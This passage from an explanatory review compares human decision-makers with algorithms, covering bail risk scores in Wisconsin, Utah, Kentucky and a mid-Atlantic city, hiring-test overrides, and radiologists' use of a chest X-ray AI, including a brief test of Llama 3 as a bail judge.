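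The method also requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision, which is plausible because a defendant would not normally know whether the judge had a printout. It further requires that seeing the score in one case not change the judge's decisions in others. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more likely, and an earlier check supported the assumption. Still, a judge who reads hundreds of printouts may learn roughly how the points work and apply them in cases without a printout. That would make the score look less useful than it is.

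### Why the machine alone can only be bounded

The trial had no group of cases in which the court simply followed the recommendation, so the machine's own error rate is harder to estimate. Researchers know what the PSA would have recommended in every case. Where the judge gave a signature bond, they also know how the person behaved, and so whether the recommendation was right. Where the judge chose cash bail and the recommendation was also cash bail, both were right or both were wrong, so the case does not affect the comparison.

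In the remaining cases, the judge set cash bail and the recommendation was a signature bond. These were 9.4% of the cases in which the judge could not see the score. Either the judge or the recommendation was wrong in each of them, but nobody knows which.

The researchers therefore calculate the result under two extreme assumptions: either all of these people would have avoided a new arrest, so the recommendation was right every time, or all of them would have had one, so the judge was right every time. The true difference lies between these two bounds, which are almost 19 points apart. Data from the other half of the trial, in which the judge could see the score, narrow the gap to at most 15 points. In that half, more of the people recommended for a signature bond got one, so the researchers could see how more of them behaved.

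### What the Wisconsin trial found

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the score to the judge did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Nor did it significantly change either kind of mistake on its own, or the results for men, women, white or non-white defendants. The researchers describe their estimates as relatively precise, but a trial with fewer than 2,000 cases could easily miss an improvement of two or three percentage points, so it is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

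The overrides did not clearly get better either. If the score helped the judge see which recommendations to reject, the judge should have correctly released more defendants against a recommendation of cash bail when the score was visible. The researchers found no significant increase.

The score alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. Across the two groups, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge set it in about 25%. The score's stricter recommendations would not clearly have reduced the number of people who went home and were arrested again.

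The judge was clearly better overall than the score alone only if one needless cash bail is weighted at least 1.78 times as heavily as one release followed by a new arrest. If the two mistakes are weighted equally, the bounds are too wide to show whether the judge or the score alone made fewer mistakes, except among non-white defendants, for whom the score alone clearly made more. The researchers tried weights from one hundredth to one hundred, and the score alone was not clearly better at any of them.

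For new violent crime, the 2024 preprint reports that the judge was clearly better even if a needless cash bail was only 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by a violent arrest. This is unsurprising because only 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest. Almost all cash bail is therefore needless by this measure, and the harsher decision-maker will nearly always look worse.

This result differs from most older research on formulas and experts, in which the formula usually did at least as well. It also differs from evidence in other courts that most judges' overrides are worse than the algorithm's recommendations. The Dane County judge heard from lawyers about things that the PSA leaves out, which may explain the difference. The county's rule for turning scores into recommendations may also have been too strict. Imai and colleagues had already suggested that its recommendations were needlessly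 severe unless a new crime or a missed court date is very harmful. A county could correct that by raising the cut-off from 5 to 6, without changing the points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a simple rule for when to show judges the score. The best one they found would show it only when the scores for missing court and new crime were both fairly high and the violence flag was present. Compared with never showing the score, this rule would lower the error rate by about one percentage point.

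### A language model in the judge's place

The same method can test any machine that makes a recommendation in every case, even one that wasn't used in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, an openly available large language model. They prompted it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that go into the PSA, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain why. The prompt also said to avoid unnecessary incarceration but to set cash bail if the risks were too high.

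Llama 3's decisions would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's, overall and in every group of defendants. False negatives generally did not differ significantly. This result is weak evidence about what language models can do, because Llama 3 dates from 2024 and much more capable models have appeared since. Llama 3 also had only the facts used for the PSA, without the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said, and the prompt didn't specify how much risk was too much.

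### Limits of the Wisconsin evidence

The 2025 paper uses interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial and presents the results as an illustration of its method. The 2021 paper says a single judge heard the cases, while the county refers to court commissioners, the officials who handle first appearances there. Either way, the results reflect the decisions of very few people, and another judge might respond to the score differently.

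Dane County announced in a 2019 memo, before the trial's results were in, that from January 2020 it would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later reported on the whole trial. According to the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, the final report found "modest" effects on decisions, in the direction of the recommendations. That fits the small rise in agreement in the interim data.

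In their early analysis, Imai and colleagues also saw signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high risk scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. They found little effect on differences between racial groups. They called this evidence only suggestive, and women made up a fifth of the defendants.

### The Utah trial

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from the Utah trial, which is about five times as many cases as in the interim data from Wisconsin. The arrests took place in four counties. The trial again randomised whether the judge saw the PSA, but this time by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group.

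Utah's judges made this first decision without a hearing, so nobody spoke for the defendant or the prosecution. They logged in to an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal record they chose to look up. The trial excluded people whose out-of-state records Utah's software could not read.

In the table, "release" means release without cash bail.

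| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release | Cash bail or stricter | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Cash bail or stricter | Release | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Cash bail or stricter | Cash bail or stricter | 29.0% | 30.3% |

The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. Without the score, they set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 9.4% in Wisconsin. Seeing the score reduced this to 46.1%. The share of people they released rose from 18.3% to 23.6%, far more than chance would explain in a trial of this size. Judges who saw the score still set bail for about seven in ten of the people the PSA recommended for release.

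The score therefore made Utah's judges more lenient, while in Dane County it left the number of signature bonds unchanged. Its effect depends on what judges do without it, so a result from one court may not apply to another. A score may also have more influence on a judge who has only a thin file than on one who has just heard from two lawyers.

The paper also gives the share of people in each cell who had a new arrest within two years. Combining these shares gives overall rates of about 16% without the score and 17% with it, a gap that could be due to chance. Selective labels do not affect this comparison, because it covers everyone in both groups. The result suggests that the score led to more releases without a large rise in new arrests. It does not show whether the judges released the right people, and it cannot rule out a small rise in crime.

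### Risk scores and triage scores

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to get into trouble if released. Imai and colleagues argue that this is the wrong question for a judge who has to choose between release and bail. The judge also needs to know what bail would change. They divide defendants into four types:

| Type | New arrest if released? | New arrest if given cash bail? | What bail does |
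|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | Imposes a needless burden |
| Preventable | Yes | No | Prevents a crime |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | Prevents nothing |
| Backlash | No | Yes | Leads to a crime |

The backlash type may seem odd, but paying bail can leave someone short of money, and a person in that position might steal.

A risk score cannot distinguish defendants whose new arrest cash bail would prevent from those who would be arrested anyway, because both groups would be arrested again if released without bail. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail, and cash bail would cut the first defendant's chance to 10% but leave the second's at 40%. They have the same risk score, but only the first is a good candidate for bail.

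The Wisconsin analysis has the same weakness, as the paper acknowledges. It treats cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would have been arrested again if released on a signature bond, whether or not bail would have prevented the arrest. In the early Wisconsin data, 110 of the 481 people who got cash bail were arrested again anyway.

Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each type. They use the idea to evaluate decisions and have not built a score for any court. This evaluation requires stronger assumptions than the Wisconsin method did, because nobody can observe the same person both on release and on bail.

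One assumption is that the value of a decision is the sum of separate parts, one for what happened and one for what would have happened under each alternative. Researchers can then estimate each part from group averages without knowing which type any one person is. The other assumption is that, among cases with the same information on file, the judge's choice is unrelated to how the person would behave. That would be hard to believe in Dane County, where the judge heard things that researchers did not. It is more plausible in Utah, where researchers obtained the files that the judges read, but it could still fail if, for example, a judge recognised a defendant's name.

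### When showing the score is worthwhile

Because this approach assigns a loss to each outcome, the value of showing the score depends on the losses one assumes. Imai and colleagues set the loss from a new arrest after release at 1 and varied the loss from cash bail itself, the loss from a new arrest after bail, and "regret", an extra loss that applies when a different decision would have led to no new arrest.

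Whether a court should show judges the score depends on how harmful it considers cash bail relative to a new arrest. Suppose, as an invented example, that showing the score leads judges to release 50 more people without cash bail in every 1,000 cases, which leads to seven more new arrests. If cash bail is a tenth as harmful as a new arrest, the extra releases avoid harm equal to five arrests, which is less than the seven added, so the court should withhold the score. If cash bail is a fifth as harmful, they avoid harm equal to ten arrests, so the court should show it.

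The Utah results follow this pattern. Judges who saw the score were more lenient, so showing it was better under a wider range of other assumptions when cash bail was assigned a greater loss. Including a small amount of regret also strengthened the case for showing the score, because regret adds to the penalty for needless bail. Larger amounts made less difference, because in this set-up regret also adds to the penalty for releasing someone whom bail would have kept out of trouble.

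Giving more weight to a new arrest after bail also generally favoured showing the score, except for new violent crime with no regret, where it had the opposite effect. Under some combinations of weights, judges did better without the score, and under others the data were inconclusive.

The researchers also looked for the best simple decision rule for each set of weights, considering only rules with at most two successive questions about a case. Under some weights, the best rule would mean much less cash bail than judges now set, and under others it would mean more. When both cash bail and regret were weighted heavily, the value of the judges' decisions, with or without the score, fell much more sharply than that of the best rule.

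Researchers could get the answer they want by choosing how to weight different mistakes, but they can't avoid choosing weights. An ordinary error rate weights all mistakes equally, and a county's cut-off between a signature bond and cash bail also implies a weighting. Imai and colleagues leave the choice to decision-makers, who they say should follow their own values.

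## Judges and hiring managers who overrule the algorithm

Much of the enthusiasm for bail algorithms came from a simulation in which judges could not overrule the algorithm. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past cases from New York City and estimated what would have happened if the city had jailed the defendants the model rated most risky. The city could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

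The two figures are opposite ends of a range, so a city could not have both in full. Both compare the algorithm alone with judges' own decisions. A city whose judges kept the final say would get these gains only if the judges followed the algorithm or overruled it only when their own judgement was better.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tested whether judges know better than the algorithm, using records from a large mid-Atlantic city. The detailed figures below come from their 2023 working paper, which covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

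The city built its own risk assessment tool and updated it several times using data on local defendants. The tool adds up points for facts such as age, criminal record and current charges, and gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for a new arrest and release, usually with regular check-ins, for those who score lower. The tool recommended detention in 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations.

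A judge might override the tool for two different reasons. She might agree with it about who is risky but want to release more people, or fewer. Or she might disagree about who is risky. Only the disagreement about risk tests her skill at prediction, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

Δ = M_judge − M_algorithm

M is the share of released defendants who then miss court or are arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, M_algorithm is the misconduct rate that would have followed from releasing the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means a judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

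In the invented example below, 15 of 100 defendants would get into trouble if released, and both the judge and the algorithm release 85.

| Outcome | Judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then got into trouble | 14 | 12 |
| Released, no trouble | 71 | 73 |
| Detained, would have got into trouble | 1 | 3 |
| Detained needlessly | 14 | 12 |

Of the 85 people the judge releases, 14 (16.5%) commit misconduct, compared with 14.1% of those the algorithm releases. The algorithm also detains fewer people needlessly. When the release rate is fixed, the two kinds of mistake always rise or fall together, so we can compare the judge with the algorithm without deciding which kind of mistake is worse.

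Because of selective labels, real data lack some of the outcomes needed to evaluate the algorithm, since nobody knows how the people whom judges detained would have behaved if released. To address this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants almost at random within each shift. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released many more of them. If one judge had released everyone below a given risk score, her cases would show the misconduct rate for that whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate in the group against her misconduct rate, drew a straight line through the points and used it to estimate the misconduct rate at 100% release. They repeated this for a range of risk-score cut-offs.

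The answer depends on that line continuing straight to 100%. The researchers also tried a curved line, and a version that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. With this last version, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment, the data would show only that the share of judges who did worse was between 0% and 98%.

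### How the judges did

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. The researchers estimate that this led to about 300 extra offences a year, including missed court dates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. These are estimates for the whole group, because most judges heard too few cases for the researchers to grade them individually with confidence.

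Nearly 70% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be under half, though even that would be remarkable. Among the people whom judges released, 15.9% got into trouble, and the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if everybody had been released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that only about 9% of the people they detained would have got into trouble. That estimate is very rough, and the detained group may have been as risky as the released group. But if judges were choosing well, the detained group should have been much riskier.

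(Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13.2, because more people would have been free.)

The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of missed court or a new arrest, so it is harder than usual to defend their decisions by saying they were pursuing some other goal. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crimes. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

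The city's points table was also a fairly weak benchmark. When judges were compared with a machine-learning model like the one in the New York simulation, the share who did worse rose to 95%.

Every judge in this court saw the score, so the comparison is between assisted judges and the machine alone. The best judges beat the machine, which is the harder half of the test for synergy. But nobody knows how any of these judges would have decided without the score, so the comparison cannot show whether it improved their decisions (augmentation).

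### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, political party, gender, race, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor did not predict which judges were in the better group. Only past police work did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

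The difference seems to come from private information. To check this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' release decisions from the facts the algorithm also used. The model captures a judge's usual habits but leaves out whatever else she responded to in a particular case. The better judges outperformed the model of their own habits, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else the weaker judges responded to made their decisions less accurate.

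Dawes and colleagues had reported that the part of an expert's judgement that a weighted sum cannot reproduce did not correlate with later outcomes. That seems to be wrong for a minority of these judges. The weaker group's misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and the better group's was 1.5 points below it. But the researchers put a judge in the better group if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members probably did do worse.

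Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included details the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and notes from a pretrial officer. Weaker judges were less likely than better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people with an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct.

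Judges released fewer defendants after a hearing for an unrelated person who had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. The release rate fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then recovered. Nearly all of the drop came from the weaker judges and affected non-white defendants. Misconduct among those released barely changed, so the judges had not picked out riskier people to detain.

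In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money when deciding on cash bail, and less to demographic facts such as race. The researchers suggest that courts could teach judges which facts are worth considering. That is plausible, but nobody has tested whether such training helps weaker judges improve.

The better judges' results may partly reflect the conditions they imposed rather than better prediction, if treatment or supervision keeps people out of trouble. They imposed drug and alcohol conditions about 9 points more often than the other judges, and supervision about 13 points more often, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. The court would benefit either way, but an algorithm given the same private information would not reproduce the benefit of the conditions unless it also recommended them.

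### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

Judges can also follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, her mistake may be on the news, but nobody will know if she jails someone who would have come back to court. When the algorithm recommends release, she can cite the recommendation if the release goes wrong.

Albright tested this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) by separating predictions from recommendations. Somebody has to decide which predictions, such as "this defendant is at moderate risk", should lead to which recommendations, such as "release him without money bail". Most courts introduce both at once, but Kentucky already had predictions when it added recommendations in June 2011.

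*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces Kentucky's scoring sheet, which had 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), no settled local address (2), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, the top of the moderate band. One earlier felony conviction would have raised the score to 14, which was high risk. A pretrial officer described the case to the judge by telephone and could mention the risk band, but did not give the exact score.

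The new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the formula. About 90% of cases qualified, but judges had been granting such "lenient bail" in only 32%. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

After this law, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%, but did not rise in the same way for high-risk defendants. Because judges could already hear the risk band before the law, the change suggests that recommendations do more than inform them.

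One complication is that the law also required judges to consider the risk band, which had previously been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the bands in about 80% of cases, by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the band changes but the recommendation does not. After allowing for the remaining 20%, she found that the recommendation itself made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Lenient bail also rose by 14 or 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though a judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk.

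Albright's explanation, as she told McKay, is that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The Kentucky data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Some judges may have complied because they took the law as an instruction, or because agreeing was quicker than giving a reason. The data do show that judges changed their decisions for some reason other than a new prediction.

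A study of elections also suggests that judges think about blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Greater agreement with an algorithm is therefore not good evidence that judges have learned to use it well.

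Kentucky's recommendations also created a racial gap in lenient bail, which the legislature presumably did not intend. In an earlier version of her paper, Albright (2024) estimated that the recommendations raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk got lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the gap was about 10 points, even between defendants with the same scores.

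Most of this gap came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations, and when Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded, the racial difference shrank by about 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Megan Stevenson, who published the first study of the reform in 2018, also found that uneven responses across the state widened racial gaps. A rule that treats equal scores equally can therefore increase inequality if the people applying it can ignore it and do so more in some places than others.

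If every judge had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so judges' discretion made it larger. This comparison does not settle whether the scores themselves were fair.

### Managers who make exceptions to a job test

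Employers must also decide how much discretion to allow. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was not hired.

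The researchers measured the quality of hires mainly by how long people stayed. Length of stay matters in these jobs because workers spend much of their short time with the firm in paid training. In an early version of the study, people hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Managers still made the decisions, so this is augmentation, at least by that measure.

But managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. A manager who meets an applicant might notice reliability or enthusiasm that a test misses, and if most exceptions were based on such knowledge, they should have led to better hires. The pattern suggests that many exceptions came from bias or error instead, and that the firms might have done even better by allowing fewer.

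The evidence is less direct than in the bail study, because it compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, and compares neither group with a firm that always followed the test. Some apparent exceptions may not have been the manager's choice, since an applicant rated green can turn a job down. Managers might also have chosen people who would leave sooner but do better work, but the researchers checked for this and thought it an unlikely explanation.

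The number of exceptions these managers made predicted their results, so an employer could learn something by counting them. Among the 62 judges, the number of overrides did not predict accuracy, so a court could not identify its best judges by ranking them on how often they overrode the algorithm.

### Why the judge did better in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, following the PSA's recommendations would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. But in the mid-Atlantic city, following the algorithm would have led to better decisions than those of nine out of ten judges. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their different results.

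| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | PSA, with the same points everywhere | Built and updated on local defendants |
| Tool recommends bail or detention | About 36% of cases | 16% of cases |
| Judge sets cash bail (Dane) or defendant stays in jail (city) | About 25% of cases | 17% of cases |
| How the study tests the tool | Recommendations as written | At each judge's own release rate |
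| Errors counted | New arrests after release, and needless cash bail | Missed court or new arrests among people released |
| Judge's information | Police account, often with details from lawyers | Mostly a written report |
| Judges | One or very few | 62 |

The cut-off for recommending bail could produce the conflict by itself. In the invented example above, the judge makes 28 mistakes (14 bad releases and 14 needless detentions) and the algorithm makes 24. Suppose a county sets a stricter cut-off, so that the same algorithm releases only 70 people. Eight of them get into trouble, and 23 of the 30 people it detains are there needlessly, for a total of 31 mistakes. The algorithm now makes more mistakes than the judge, even though it ranks defendants as well as before.

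Something similar may have happened in Dane County, where the rule recommended cash bail much more often than the judge set it. The trial there tested whether the county should follow its rule as written, while the mid-Atlantic study tested whether judges or the algorithm better distinguished risky defendants from safe ones. A tool can fail the first test and pass the second, so the results do not strictly contradict each other.

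The measure of error matters for the same reason. The Wisconsin result depended on how heavily needless cash bail was weighted against new arrests. The mid-Atlantic comparison doesn't need such weights because it holds the release rate fixed. The type of misconduct counted probably doesn't explain the difference between the findings. The Wisconsin analysis counted new arrests but not missed court dates, and the mid-Atlantic results were similar when the researchers did the same.

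No one knows whether the cut-off explains the whole difference. Researchers could learn more by loosening the Dane County rule until it recommended cash bail in about 25% of cases, as often as the judge set it, and repeating the comparison. Selective labels would still leave a range of possible answers, but the rule's severity would no longer make the score look worse.

The remaining explanations are conjecture. The mid-Atlantic tool may have been better because the city built it from its own records, but nobody has tried both tools on the same defendants. The Dane County judge may also have had better private information from the lawyers at the hearing. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judge had usually decided before speaking to anyone, the hearing lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never present. If this explains the difference, overrides should be more accurate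 in courts with fuller hearings, which researchers could check.

The Dane County judge may also have been unusually good. About one in ten of the mid-Atlantic judges beat the algorithm, and a trial that depends on one or very few judges could easily have included a judge that good.

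## Radiologists given an AI's reading of chest X-rays

Radiology is easier to study than bail, where researchers have to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released. Researchers can show the same old X-ray to many radiologists, with and without a machine's prediction, and compare every answer with one standard. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. They first released their results in 2023, and the figures below come from the August 2026 version. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

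### How the experiment worked

The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can change a diagnosis. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood. It is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, but blood and cancer become more likely if there was no cough.

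The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition based only on the image. Before they began, the radiologists read about its accuracy, looked at 50 X-rays alongside its predictions, and had to answer questions about the AI correctly. For each patient, they used a slider to give their own probability for each condition, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

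A radiologist who sees an X-ray twice may remember it, so the researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists read X-rays from 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The second and third versions show how each radiologist's judgement of the same patient changed.

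Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, supplied the answers the study treated as correct. Each specialist estimated the probability of each condition for every patient, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. These answers are expert opinion and could be wrong, but most of the conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, shows up only in imaging, surgery or an autopsy. Because the specialists judged every patient, the study avoids the problem of selective labels.

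The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists, on the 0.5-to-1 ranking measure that researchers also use for bail tools. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's reading scored 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked.

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends partly on whose answers are used as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues used the average answers of the other participants instead of the specialists' answers, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists.

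### AI predictions and clinical history

The researchers measured error as the distance between the probability a radiologist gave and the correct answer. If a condition was present and the radiologist gave it 70%, the error was 30 points. When radiologists saw only the X-ray, their average error was 22.6 points.

| What the radiologist also saw | Change in average error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
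| AI predictions | +0.3 points | 0.4 |
| Clinical history | −0.9 points | 0.4 |
| Extra effect of having both | +0.1 points | 0.5 |

The clinical history reduced the error by about 4%, while the AI's predictions made no clear difference, even though the radiologists took them into account. When the radiologists could see the predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%, and they took about 4% longer over each patient.

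The benefit of the history is small and depends somewhat on the analysis. It shrank to 0.2 points, which could be chance, when the researchers first corrected the radiologists' probabilities for over- and underconfidence. The specialists had read the history before setting the standard, which may have favoured radiologists who saw it. The AI's average effect also varied with the standard, from an improvement of 0.6 points to a worsening of 1.9. None of these analyses shows a large average benefit from the AI.

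### When the AI was sure and when it was not

The average effect was near zero because large effects in opposite directions offset each other. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was between 20% and 60%. Too few cases had high predictions to draw firm conclusions about them.

The AI improved the radiologists' assessments when they had been unsure, and worsened them when they had been confident that a condition was absent.

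The radiologists' answers got worse when they saw the AI's predictions, so they must have been combining the evidence wrongly. This rules out the simplest account of how people use advice, which is that they are Bayesians, combining evidence exactly as probability theory requires. A Bayesian cannot do worse on average with more information, because a prediction that adds nothing to what they already know leaves their answer unchanged.

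### Two errors in combining the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' behaviour with an equation that works in odds. (A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.) In simplified notation:

log(odds with AI) = b × log(LR) + d × log(odds without AI)

LR, the likelihood ratio, is how much more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. The weights b and d show how strongly the radiologist responds to the AI and to their own reading.

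For a Bayesian, both weights equal 1. A Bayesian also calculates LR only among patients whose X-rays gave the radiologist the same impression, so that it measures what the AI's reading adds to that impression. Calculating LR among all patients is correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's reading as independent evidence when it rests largely on what the radiologist already knows.

The researchers fitted several versions of the equation to 11,420 readings. The version with correlation neglect fitted by far the best, with weights of 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on the radiologist's own reading. So the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also double-counted the information that its reading and their own had in common.

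Underreliance alone could not have caused the harm. The researchers prove that a person who makes only this mistake, and gives their own reading its full weight, never decides worse with the AI than without it, because they adjust in the right direction but not far enough. Correlation neglect can make a person adjust too far or in the wrong direction.

The evidence for correlation neglect is also stronger. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for over- and underconfidence before fitting the equation, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.64, but the version with correlation neglect still fitted best.

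Radiologists lowered their probabilities, on average, when the AI gave a condition a very low probability. This counts against another possible explanation, that fear of lawsuits makes them willing to raise a probability when the AI's is high but never to lower one.

### Counting one shadow twice

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a faint shadow that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. The odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The radiologist then sees the AI's prediction, which is also 31%.

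If the AI has detected only the same shadow, its prediction adds no information, and the right answer is still 31%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence will multiply the odds by four again, giving 16 to 9, or 64%. That answer would be correct if the AI had detected a separate, equally telling sign that the radiologist missed.

| What the AI detected | Correct probability | Full correlation neglect | With the estimated weights |
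|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 31% | 64% | 41% |
| A separate, equally telling sign | 64% | 64% | 41% |

The last column uses the weights of 0.26 and 0.88. A radiologist who behaves like the average participant arrives at 41% in both cases, which is too high in one and too low in the other. The error can change what happens to the patient. The typical radiologist in the study treated a needless follow-up as half as bad as a missed condition, which implies recommending follow-up whenever the probability is above one in three. In the first row, double counting leads to a needless follow-up because 41% is above that threshold.

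The neglect can also move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist sees a large shadow and thinks the condition has a 50% chance of being present, but the AI gives it only 20%. The radiologist should go below 50%, because the AI's figure already takes the shadow into account and would normally be higher if the shadow were a sign of the condition. But 20% is twice the usual rate, so a radiologist who neglects this overlap treats it as further evidence for the condition and, with the estimated weights, goes up to 55%.

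This fits the results for predictions between 20% and 60%. Radiologists raised their probabilities on average when they saw such a prediction, while a Bayesian would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how correlation neglect should affect each one.

| Predicted effect of correlation neglect | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change for a Bayesian |
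|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The average of the rows, weighted by their shares, is an observed change of +0.2 points, matching the near-zero average given earlier. The same calculation for the Bayesian gives a reduction of nearly 8 points, about a third of the radiologists' error. Some of that reduction may come from correcting the radiologists' own over- and underconfidence, which would not require an AI.

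### Why the researchers would divide the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgement, a hospital might do better to delegate. This means sending each case, or each part of a task, to either the person or the machine instead of having both judge it. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best policy for a hospital that first runs the AI on every X-ray, then chooses between the AI alone, a radiologist who does not see the prediction, and a radiologist who does.

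When the AI gave a condition a very low probability, its predictions helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists working alone did better than either the AI or radiologists who saw its prediction. An assisted radiologist is therefore rarely the best choice.

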